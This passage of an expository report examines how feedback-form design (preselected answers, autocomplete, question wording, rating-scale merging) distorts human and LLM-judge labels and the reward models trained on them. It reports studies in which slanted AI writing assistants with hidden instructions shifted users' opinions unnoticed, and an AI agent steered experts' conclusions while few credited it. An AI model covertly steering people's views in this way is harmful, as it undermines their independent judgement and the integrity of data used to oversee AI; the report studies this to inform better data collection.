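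Workers also pick up habits that don't come from the sample answers. In one common task, they read a sentence and write another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Many contradictions contain "not", so a model can often predict the label without the first sentence. In *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, Han, Kim and Oh trained a model on the workers' sentences alone, and it beat random guessing by 18.9 percentage points.

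They then gave another group of workers a word to include in each sentence, chosen because earlier workers had seldom used it with that label. The model's advantage fell to 9.7 points, but the average time for 45 sentences rose from about 24 minutes to 53. Workers who could choose from five words took 38 minutes on average, and the model's advantage was 11.1 points. A preset can therefore make written data more varied if the designer picks it to counteract a known habit. Each group had only 15 workers, and some in the one-word group complained that the task sometimes felt impossible.

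### Writing with opinionated suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused for about a second and a half, and the writer could accept them word by word with the tab key.

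Separate judges rated every sentence and found that people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong opposite effect. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group.

People wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains only part of the effect. The comparison is not conclusive, because people chose how long to spend, and those with firmer opinions may have written for longer.

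Few writers noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. When the suggestions matched their own view, 10% of writers called them unbalanced, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. An annotator's claim that autocomplete made no difference is therefore weak evidence.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others later confirmed the shift in attitudes on other social issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) covers their two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than prewritten arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the change.

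The closest evidence on how writing aids affect critiques of chatbot responses comes from earlier studies of movie and restaurant reviews. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively biased writing aid and more negative ones with a negatively biased aid. Autocomplete in a comment box could affect critiques of a chatbot in the same way, and annotators who write the comment before giving a score might then choose a score to match.

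Text on the screen can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know", even when the answer appeared without anyone asking for it. People with access were right about a third as often as those without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but people still declined far less often than they did without AI. People may therefore rarely use a Skip button when it appears beside a confident suggestion.

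### PRISM's conversation types

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so the form could influence the topics of conversations as well as the scores on its slider. Before each conversation, they chose one of three types. An unguided conversation could be about anything. A values-guided one had to be about something important to the participant, and the instructions mentioned work, religion, family and relationships, politics and culture. A controversy-guided one had to be about a subject of disagreement in the participant's community, culture or country. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations of each type, partly to avoid a dataset full of greetings.

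Conversation type strongly predicted the topic. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, leaving out the 30% that fit none. After accounting for participants' age, sex, religion, ethnicity and region of birth, they found that conversation type was significantly associated with every topic except climate change. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict were linked to controversy-guided conversations, while recipes, travel and popular culture were linked to unguided ones.

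The topics linked to values-guided conversations resembled the examples in the instructions. They included managing relationships at work and in the family, looking for a job, and religion. People might have chosen these subjects anyway, since they matter to almost everyone. A version of the instructions without examples would have shown how much of the resemblance came from the examples.

Another note, headed "Need some inspiration?", suggested writing a recipe, planning an event, having a casual chat, seeking advice or asking about current events. Kirk and colleagues wanted to encourage variety without limiting people to the examples, but they did not compare the note with a blank screen, so its effect is unknown.

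PRISM's form also gave participants a list of possible reasons for their choices. After each conversation, they rated how important each quality on the list, such as being well written, had been to their choice, and how well the response had performed on it. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated for every quality except safety, but both were only weakly related to what participants had said they valued in the opening survey. Participants may have chosen responses for what those responses did well, but they may also have given similar ratings because they saw the same list twice in quick succession. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the model or the design of the task could explain the weak link with the survey.

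### Changing the question to change the preference

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately influenced annotators, which most designers try to avoid. Training methods assume a formula for how people choose, and the researchers tried to make annotators' choices fit it better without changing what the annotators wanted.

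Participants learned the scoring, then compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. In a simplified version of the scoring, each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, while Path B goes three moves towards it and collects none.

A has scored 0 points and B has scored −3, so someone who judges by points earned so far, called *partial return*, prefers A. Someone who judges by the quality of the decisions prefers B, because after B the vehicle can still finish with 40 points, the most that was possible from the start. After A, it is 13 moves from the goal and can finish with 37 at best. The shortfall from the best possible score is called *regret*, and is 3 for A and 0 for B. If partial return or regret replaces the scores in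 the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is about 95% under partial return and 5% under regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether changes to the form or to people's training moved choices towards either formula, compared with a control group:

| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure beside each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
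| Teach people to calculate the figure | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No difference |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | Small shift, not significant |

In the first experiment, nobody told participants to use the figure on the screen. A real feedback form could not display that figure because the developer does not know people's true scoring in advance. The training might have failed to carry over for regret because regret is tiring to calculate. The control group's choices also already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

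The rewording was slight. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In another experiment, the grid had tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and one group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this would make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did move significantly closer to the regret formula, which was not the aim. Designers can change preference data by rewording a question, but they can't reliably predict the effect without testing it.

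These experiments provide little evidence of how large such effects are for chatbots. The difference between the two formulas mostly disappears when people compare single responses, although it could matter for long conversations or AI agents that take many steps.

### Asking about experience first

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, put questions about people's lives before a hate speech task. The 104 annotators each labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender. All the posts were ambiguous, contained no slurs and could pass as ordinary opinion. Before labelling, 60 of the annotators went through three extra steps:

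1. They read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants.
2. A chatbot asked up to five questions about their own connection to the subject.
3. A model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they reviewed and could reopen while labelling.

The other 44 started labelling straight away. On a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), the group that had discussed its experience gave an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others. It used the "clearly harmful" label 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the others. A larger share of that group worked on the immigration posts, which could distort the overall averages, but it gave higher harm ratings to 25 of the 30 posts.

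The groups also gave different reasons. In a sample of 240 written explanations, 51% of those from the first group drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 21% of those from the control group. Explanations based only on the literal wording made up 13% of the first group's and 41% of the control group's.

The extra steps might have brought relevant knowledge to mind. They might also have led annotators to think the researchers expected them to find harm, which psychologists call a demand effect. Munir and colleagues argue against a demand effect because labels became more varied after the conversation, whereas pressure towards a single expected answer should make people agree more. But labels would also become more varied if only some annotators responded to the pressure.

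The pattern differed by subject. For posts about gender, the average barely changed (from 2.94 to 2.88) while the labels became more spread out, as the researchers' explanation predicts. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in spread, which fits a demand effect just as well. Each subject had only six to ten posts, so both patterns are tentative.

### Distortion or help?

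If annotators construct a preference only when someone asks for it, a blank form leaves them with whatever comes to mind first rather than revealing an undistorted preference. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of asking people how sentences in a text are connected, using 1,200 examples. Each method pushed annotators towards certain answers and was better at bringing out some kinds of connection, so neither could serve as a neutral baseline for measuring the other's bias.

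Comparing a text with one that has the opposite slant can separate some distortion from help. Suppose a response gets an average harm score of 50 on a blank form, 62 after a text that emphasises risks and 46 after an equally strong one that emphasises benefits. The slant shifts the score by 8 points, half the difference between 62 and 46. Those two scores average 54, so reading a text also raises the score by 4 points, whichever way it is slanted. The 8-point shift is hard to defend as help because its direction depends on which text the designer chose. The 4-point rise could come from more careful thought or from a demand effect.

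By this test, almost all the effect in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues was steering. The two assistants moved the opinions people expressed by equal amounts in opposite directions, 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. Munir and colleagues used only one version of their extra steps, so the effect in their study cannot be separated in the same way. A useful comparison group would have an equally long conversation about an unrelated part of their lives. If harm ratings rose just as much in that group, relevant experience would not be the explanation.

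The same text can both help and distort. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment in which experts followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude 86% of the time. According to a Chinese news report, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), fifty specialists in cause and effect analysed data from an invented farming cooperative with the help of an AI agent. The researchers had set the agent's preferences on four decisions at random, so chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. In explaining their conclusions, 77% of the experts reused at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the AI.

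Yet the agent also improved the work. Serious errors appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A developer who checked only for mistakes would have judged the agent a success and missed its influence on choices where either option was defensible, which preference labels often involve.

When annotators label facts, accuracy can show whether the text around the answer helped them. For opinions, researchers could ask people to judge the same response again weeks later on a blank form, or show them both versions of the text and ask which judgement they stand by. A lasting change would not prove that the text helped, since the opinionated writing assistants also changed what people said in a later survey. The Anthropic researchers suggest that an agent should present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask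 for the user's view first. Similarly, a form can collect a judgement before it shows a suggested label.

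## What shifted labels do to the trained model

A preset can change some recorded answers without changing the model trained on them. Training pools thousands of similar examples, so mistakes in different directions largely cancel, while mistakes that favour the same answer add up.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Suppose that a share P of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that random slips reverse a share e of all answers. The recorded share for A consists of the A answers that survive and the B answers that turn into A:

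(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

recorded share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2).

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the recorded share falls on the same side of one half as P. Random slips make a majority look smaller, but they don't reverse it if there are enough labels.

Retention of a preselected A can reverse it. With a share k of answers retained, the earlier formula gives A a recorded share of (1 − k)P + k, which is above one half whenever

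P > (0.5 − k) / (1 − k).

With k = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. A response that only 45% of annotators prefer would therefore win.

| True share for A | Recorded with 10% random flips | Recorded with A preselected and 10% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 37% |
| 45% | 46% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 66% | 73% |

Collecting more labels makes up for random flips. For close comparisons, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels as it would without flips when e is 0.1, and about six times as many when e is 0.3. But more labels worsen the error caused by retention. In the 45% row, the majority wrongly favours A about half the time with 100 labels, 84% of the time with 10,000, and 99.9% of the time with 100,000.

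### Which errors a model can learn

A reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the feedback form. It can learn a preset's effect only if the preset correlates with something in the text, such as a class of content, a topic or the style of the model that wrote the response.

Suppose a form always preselects the response on the left, and each response appears there half the time at random. A's recorded share is then the average of (1 − k)P + k and (1 − k)P, which is (1 − k)P + k/2. This is the formula for random flips with e = k/2, so 10% retention has the same effect as reversing 5% of labels at random.

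If the developer always puts the newest model's response on the left, every retained answer favours that model. The reward model can then learn to reward features of the newest model's writing, such as long introductions or bulleted lists. The position bias b described earlier has the same effect when one model always appears on the same side.

If a safety form preselects "safe", the default causes errors only on unsafe items, which are labelled "safe" whenever an annotator leaves it unchanged. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the chance that an item is unsafe as (1 − k)P instead of P, where k is the chance that an annotator leaves the default unchanged on an unsafe item. If k is 0.1 for every item, the developer can compensate by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45.

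That correction fails if annotators keep the default more often for some kinds of content than for others. Suppose they submit 5% of short responses and 30% of long ones without reading them, which leaves the default label of "safe" in place. If 60% of careful readers would call a response of either length unsafe, the recorded share of "unsafe" labels is 57% for short responses and 42% for long ones. The classifier can use length as a feature, so it learns to rate long responses as safer.

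### Swapped choices that people did not report

No published study appears to have trained reward models on preference data from forms with and without a preset. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from tests of swapped choices in people and artificially flipped labels in reward models.

Wu recruited 50 people through the website Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by Anthropic. After some choices, Wu showed participants the selected response on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

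Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without objection (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Psychologists call this choice blindness. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", praised the substitute as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

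The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Language models sorted the written reasons by the response they seemed to describe:

| Written reason | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one selected | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally selected | 34.5% |
| Matched the substituted response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the substitute in only about a fifth of their reasons. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. The page also showed one response with no letter beside it, so participants had to rely on memory. Many of the choices may have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

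Participants had already made a choice when the swap occurred, so this experiment did not test presets and the 91% is not an estimate of k. The result does suggest that having annotators confirm their recorded choices would catch few errors, especially if the confirmation page showed only one of the two responses.

Wu also told 15 LLM judges, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The judges could reread the reasons they had given for their choice. When Wu's prompt kept the choice but not the reasons, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and also rose significantly for three other models, but six models still detected almost every false claim. When Wu explicitly suggested that the judges reconsider, most accepted the false claim, with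 a median acceptance rate of 91.4% among the 13 models with valid results.

### Flipped labels in reward models

To test how label errors affect training, Wu randomly reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

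The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts roughly this range. For close pairs, randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, which equals one half when e is 25%.

The gap between a reward model's scores can halve without its rankings getting worse, because doubling every score would restore the gap and leave every ranking the same. Accuracy fell much less than the gap did. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it fell by 4.5.

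Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual verdicts change. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels flipped gave a different verdict on 11.3% of test pairs than DeBERTa trained on the unaltered labels. About 6.1% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.9 percentage points. Retraining on the unaltered labels with a different random seed would probably change some verdicts too.

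The reward model also relied more on length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with unaltered labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random errors can therefore strengthen an existing bias in the data, even though they favour neither answer.

Wu then flipped 30% of labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's verdict on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the clearest pairs changed 23% of verdicts and left the signal largely intact. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn most from close calls. If so, presets are a particular concern, because they should have the most influence when annotators have no firm preference.

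This result needs to be replicated before developers rely on it, because Bradley-Terry training would suggest the opposite. In that training, a wrong label on an obvious pair changes the scores more than a wrong label on a close pair.

Finally, Wu checked whether flipped labels led to worse choices of response. In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and graded the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. That model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random choice. The improvement shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%.

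Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about preferences, so the result at 50% was inevitable. The decline at lower levels is more informative, although the grader was trained on the unaltered labels and so favoured a reward model trained on them too. Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as N increased, even with half the labels flipped, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first four. A developer who watched only those scores would see improvement even when the picks were no better than random.

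Wu's label flips most closely resemble a preset that favours the left response when sides are random. With such a preset, 10% flipped labels correspond to 20% retention, which would lower DeBERTa's accuracy by about one percentage point. The comparison does not cover presets that always favour the same class or source model, which could do more damage at the same rate. Wu's models are also small for reward models, and the larger of the two kept more of its signal.

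### From the form to the model's predictions

Kern and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a form can influence a model, though they varied the layout of questions and did not preselect any answers. They trained separate versions of BERT, a small language model, on the hate speech and offensive language labels collected with each of the five forms described earlier. Every version learned from the same 2,250 tweets and predicted labels for another 750. Kern and colleagues trained each version ten times and averaged the results.

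For offensive language, they compared the forms' majority labels and the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level:

| Agreement on offensive language | Single screen compared with separate questions | Between forms with separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Model predictions | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

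The models agreed with each other more than the labels did, probably because training smoothed out random differences between annotators. But the model trained on single-screen labels still differed from the rest, as expected if those labels were shifted in one direction, because training should not smooth out a consistent shift.

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels, yet the model trained on its labels agreed with the other models (0.78 to 0.84) at least as much as they agreed with one another (0.75 to 0.81). A form can therefore change the labels without clearly affecting the model's predictions.

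The single-screen model was also the least accurate at predicting offensive language, even when tested on labels collected with its own form. Its average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, it scored 69.0%, in the middle of the range. Offensiveness has no objectively correct label, so these figures measure agreement with annotators.

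By another performance measure, the form used to collect test labels affected the results more than the form used to collect training labels. A developer who redesigns the form between two versions of a model could therefore mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model. Assisted labels can inflate test scores in a similar way.

### Rating scales and votes

Developers also shift labels after annotation, when they merge points on a scale or combine several people's ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how these decisions affect trained models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts. They rated each response for toxicity and four other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree"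 to "strongly agree".

Ali and colleagues then prepared the toxicity ratings in different ways and used each version to fine-tune seven language models with Direct Preference Optimization. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the results:

| Version of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Three points, every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
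| Five points, averaged for each response | 0.229 |
| Five points, majority vote | 0.158 |
| Five points, first rater only | 0.146 |
| Five points, unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale, and keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than majority voting. These choices had larger effects than some differences between groups of raters. For example, replacing men's ratings with women's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035, while using five points instead of two lowered it by 0.044.

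Some of the differences may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, so the unanimous version probably contained only about 260. Dropping neutral ratings also reduced the number of examples. The amount of data does not explain why averaging beat majority voting, unless the vote excluded responses without a clear majority.

The experiment shows that the same clicks can produce different models. It does not show what participants would have answered on a form with two buttons, because they all used the same five-point form. With a preset, the way a developer combines answers would also affect the size of the error. If 45% of annotators prefer A and 10% of answers are presets for A that annotators left unchanged, an average records 50.5% support for A, which is 5.5 points too high. A majority vote among a large enough group records A as the winner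 and omits the margin.

### High scores for the worst answers

A widely used preference dataset has contained values that no judge chose. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four AI responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and ability to follow instructions. Each response also has a written critique with a separate overall score.

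*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) explains how developers commonly turn these scores into pairs. The response with the highest overall score becomes "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected". A single falsely high score can therefore make a bad response the preferred one.

A processing error caused this. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen responses by score, read some at the top, and found scores of 10 beside highly negative critiques. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a report on the code-sharing site GitHub, explained that the lowest scores, 1 or less, had turned into high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5. In one example, the task was to write a question based on a scientific fact, but the response only offered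 to help with other queries.

A colleague then used a language model to estimate how positive each critique was and found about 1,800 high scores paired with negative critiques. Among the 9,964 records with top scores (apparently 9 or higher), more positive critiques tended to go with lower scores (correlation −0.60). The search also missed some negative critiques. One complained that the response contained no output, but the model classified it as 99% positive, probably because the rest of the wording was polite.

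Unlike random label flips, this error always promoted the worst responses. Many of them shared visible features, such as ignoring the task, so a model could learn to imitate them.

Argilla estimated that the problem affected about 2,000 examples, or roughly 3% of the prompts. While working on a repair, its staff ranked responses by the average of GPT-4's separate ratings instead of the overall score. According to dvilasuero's update to the description of Notus, Argilla's new model, this changed the chosen response in about half of cases. Notus then beat Zephyr-7B-beta, a similar model trained on the original scores, on the AlpacaEval test.

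Wu attributes the change in nearly half the examples to the scoring bug, but the bug affected far fewer, so most of the change must have come from replacing one kind of score with another. The comparison between Notus and Zephyr has the same problem. Argilla acknowledged that it did not know whether the repaired critique scores would work better or worse than the averaged ratings.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two kinds of score using a version of the dataset that Argilla had cleaned by hand. Models trained on the averaged ratings scored 61.0 across 11 benchmarks, while those trained on the overall scores got 60.3, so averaging may have helped Notus even apart from the bug. But averaging is not a neutral correction. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing several ratings to one verdict means favouring either helpfulness or safety when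 the two conflict.

Software can also store a default when a judge's answer goes missing. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent edits spreadsheets, another grades the work, and a third rewrites the instructions for both. The rewritten grading instructions include a warning about a case in which no score registered and the software recorded a middling value for work that the grader had called excellent. That value had the same effect as the default on an untouched slider. The instructions now require the grader always to report a plain number, but the software could also leave a missing score blank and ask the grader again.

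### Can large datasets absorb the errors?

Developers have some reason to think that mistakes like these will do little harm to the trained model. Zephyr was a successful model despite the false scores in its training data. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models appeared robust until 30% to 40% of labels were randomly flipped. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's labels agreed with human judgements only 59% to 68% of the time, so another 3% of errors might seem minor.

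These arguments work best for errors without a consistent direction. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, training on about 34,000 votes from the 2024 Chatbot Arena data cut a model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic responses. If so, the votes reflected a real preference rather than labelling errors, but training treats both the same way. A preset that consistently favoured unsafe responses could therefore also make a model less safe.

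A larger dataset does not necessarily make up for a weaker source of preferences. About 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs produced a better model than 500,000 pairs based on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The model trained on the votes scored 56.9, barely above the 56.8 it scored before preference training. The datasets differed in much more than their error rates, so this comparison does not measure how much bad labels harm a model.

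Filtering can help. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that Llama and Qwen models improved on almost all benchmarks when training left out pairs that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order. UltraFeedback users were still cleaning the data in November 2026, when *MAPES* described removing pairs with missing ratings and pairs whose chosen response had the lower score. But a filter may also discard sincere minority preferences, and it may miss mistakes caused by the form if its reward model was trained on data from the same form.

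Some training methods correct for label errors directly, but Wu objects that they depend on being able to identify the pattern of errors. For random flips, the correction is

P = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e).

For retention of a preselected A, it is

P = (recorded share − k) / (1 − k).

In the earlier example, 45% of annotators preferred A, but the form recorded A for 50.5%. The retention formula recovers the true 45%. A developer who assumed 10% random flips would get 50.6% and still conclude that most annotators preferred A. To choose the right formula, the developer needs to know which answer the form preselected, and a dataset that stores only the final label omits this information.

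## How to detect and measure the effect of a preset

To correct for a preset, a developer needs an estimate of how many answers it changed. The most reliable way to get one is to have the software choose a preset at random each time a screen loads, show it, and store it with the answer. Screens with different presets are then otherwise comparable, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the preset.

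The software should choose the preset at random for each judgement, so that changes in the preset do not coincide with changes in the day, the team or the batch of items.

### What two presets can reveal

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how much such an experiment can show about people's preferences. They applied their method to workplace pensions, but it works for any choice between two answers. For example, 70% of annotators might record response A when the form preselects A, and 50% might do so when it preselects B.

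1. With B preselected, the 50% who record A have gone against the preset. They would presumably also record A if the form preselected it.
2. With A preselected, the 30% who record B have gone against the preset in the same way.
3. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so both figures apply to all the annotators. Together, 80% would give the same answer with either preset.
4. The other 20% follow the preset, whichever it is.
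5. Among the 80%, the share who choose A is 50/80, or 62.5%.

If a_A is the share recording A when the form preselects A, and a_B is the share recording A when it preselects B, then

share who follow the preset = a_A − a_B

A's share among everyone else = a_B / (a_B + 1 − a_A).

The 20% corresponds to k in the earlier retention formula, but it also includes annotators who read the item and changed their judgment because of the preset. The experiment measures the total default effect and cannot separate these annotators from the ones k represents.

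It also can't show what the followers prefer, because their answers only repeat the preset. A's true share is 70% if they all prefer A and 50% if they all prefer B. Otherwise it is between these two recorded shares, and hiring more annotators does not narrow that range.

The calculation assumes that nobody rejects an answer because the form preselected it, but annotators who suspect a trap might do so. If 5% always chose the opposite of the preset, the same recorded shares would mean that 25% follow the preset, 70% ignore it, and 64.3% of those who ignore it choose A. The estimate of 62.5% would then be slightly too close to one half, and such annotators always bias it in that direction. If their number is unknown, the range for A's true share widens to between 20% and 100%. Most annotators could then prefer B even though A receives at least half the answers with either preset.

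Goldin and Reck also assume that people who answer the same way with both presets are expressing their real preference. But an annotator who misunderstands the definition of harm will make the same mistake with both presets, and the method will count that mistake as a real preference.

### Learning about the followers

People who follow a default may have different preferences from everyone else. In the pension data, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to join the plan.

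Doing the calculation separately for different kinds of annotator can improve the estimate. Suppose half the judgements come from new annotators, who record A 90% of the time when A is preselected and 50% when B is. The other half come from experienced annotators, who record A 50% of the time with either preset. The overall shares for A are still 70% and 50%. But 40% of the new annotators follow the preset, and 83.3% of the rest choose A, while none of the experienced ones follow it. If followers resemble other annotators with the same experience, A's true share is the average of 83.3% and 50%, or 66.7%.

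A developer can also vary how easily people follow the preset. Goldin and Reck suggest changing the time pressure, or asking some people to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Suppose that with more time, 67% record A when the form preselects A and 57% do when it preselects B. The share of people who follow the preset has fallen from 20% to 10%. The share who choose A when B is preselected has risen by seven points, and the share who choose B when A is preselected has risen by three, so the people who stopped following the preset prefer A by seven to three. If the remaining followers have similar preferences, 64% of people prefer A.

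This method works only if the extra time changes how often people follow the preset but not what they prefer. That may be a fair assumption about a pension saver who already knows the options. But an annotator with more time can read more of the response and may judge it differently.

The experiment is simpler with an LLM judge, because a developer can run each item with different presets and see which verdicts change, just as when testing the effect of response order. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, each item needs several runs with each preset.

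### How many judgements an experiment needs

Small experiments can easily miss a default effect. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which allows a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect, and 80% power, which means detecting a real effect four times in five. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgements needed with each preset is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

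The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The formula requires about 1,370 judgements per group to distinguish 70% from 65%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

Judgements by the same annotator are not independent. A strict annotator is strict on every item, so 20 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 20 people. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the required sample:

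design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of judgements per annotator and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same annotator. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,700 judgements, or 134 annotators. When Beck and colleagues planned their experiment on suggested emissions figures, they estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier labels and concluded they needed at least 2,750 annotators.

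| Shares to distinguish | Independent judgements per group | With 20 per annotator and a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 180 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 | 2,700 |
| 14.5% and 4.5% | 130 | 260 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 28,400 | 55,400 |

The last two rows use the earlier example of rare unsafe outputs and 10% unread forms. With "safe" preselected, 4.5% of outputs are labelled unsafe, compared with the true rate of 5% on a blank form. A developer would need more than 28,000 judgements in each group to detect that difference, but only about 130 to detect the difference between presets of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same share of unread forms. For rare labels, a short trial with the opposite preset therefore needs far fewer judgements than a comparison with a blank form. The developer should discard the labels from this trial afterwards, because many outputs will be wrongly labelled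 unsafe.

The right-hand column assumes each annotator sees only one preset. If every annotator sees both, in random order, one person's strictness affects both groups equally and mostly cancels out. Distinguishing 70% from 65% then takes about 1,300 judgements per group. But annotators who notice the preset keeps changing may realise it is arbitrary and stop trusting it, so this design could underestimate the effect of a preset that never changes.

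### Planted errors and a blank form

A developer can measure how far presets move answers by assigning the presets at random. To measure how often annotators miss a mistake, the developer takes items with known answers, attaches a wrong suggested label to some and a right one to the rest, and calculates the rates of undercorrection (wrong suggestions accepted) and overcorrection (right ones rejected).

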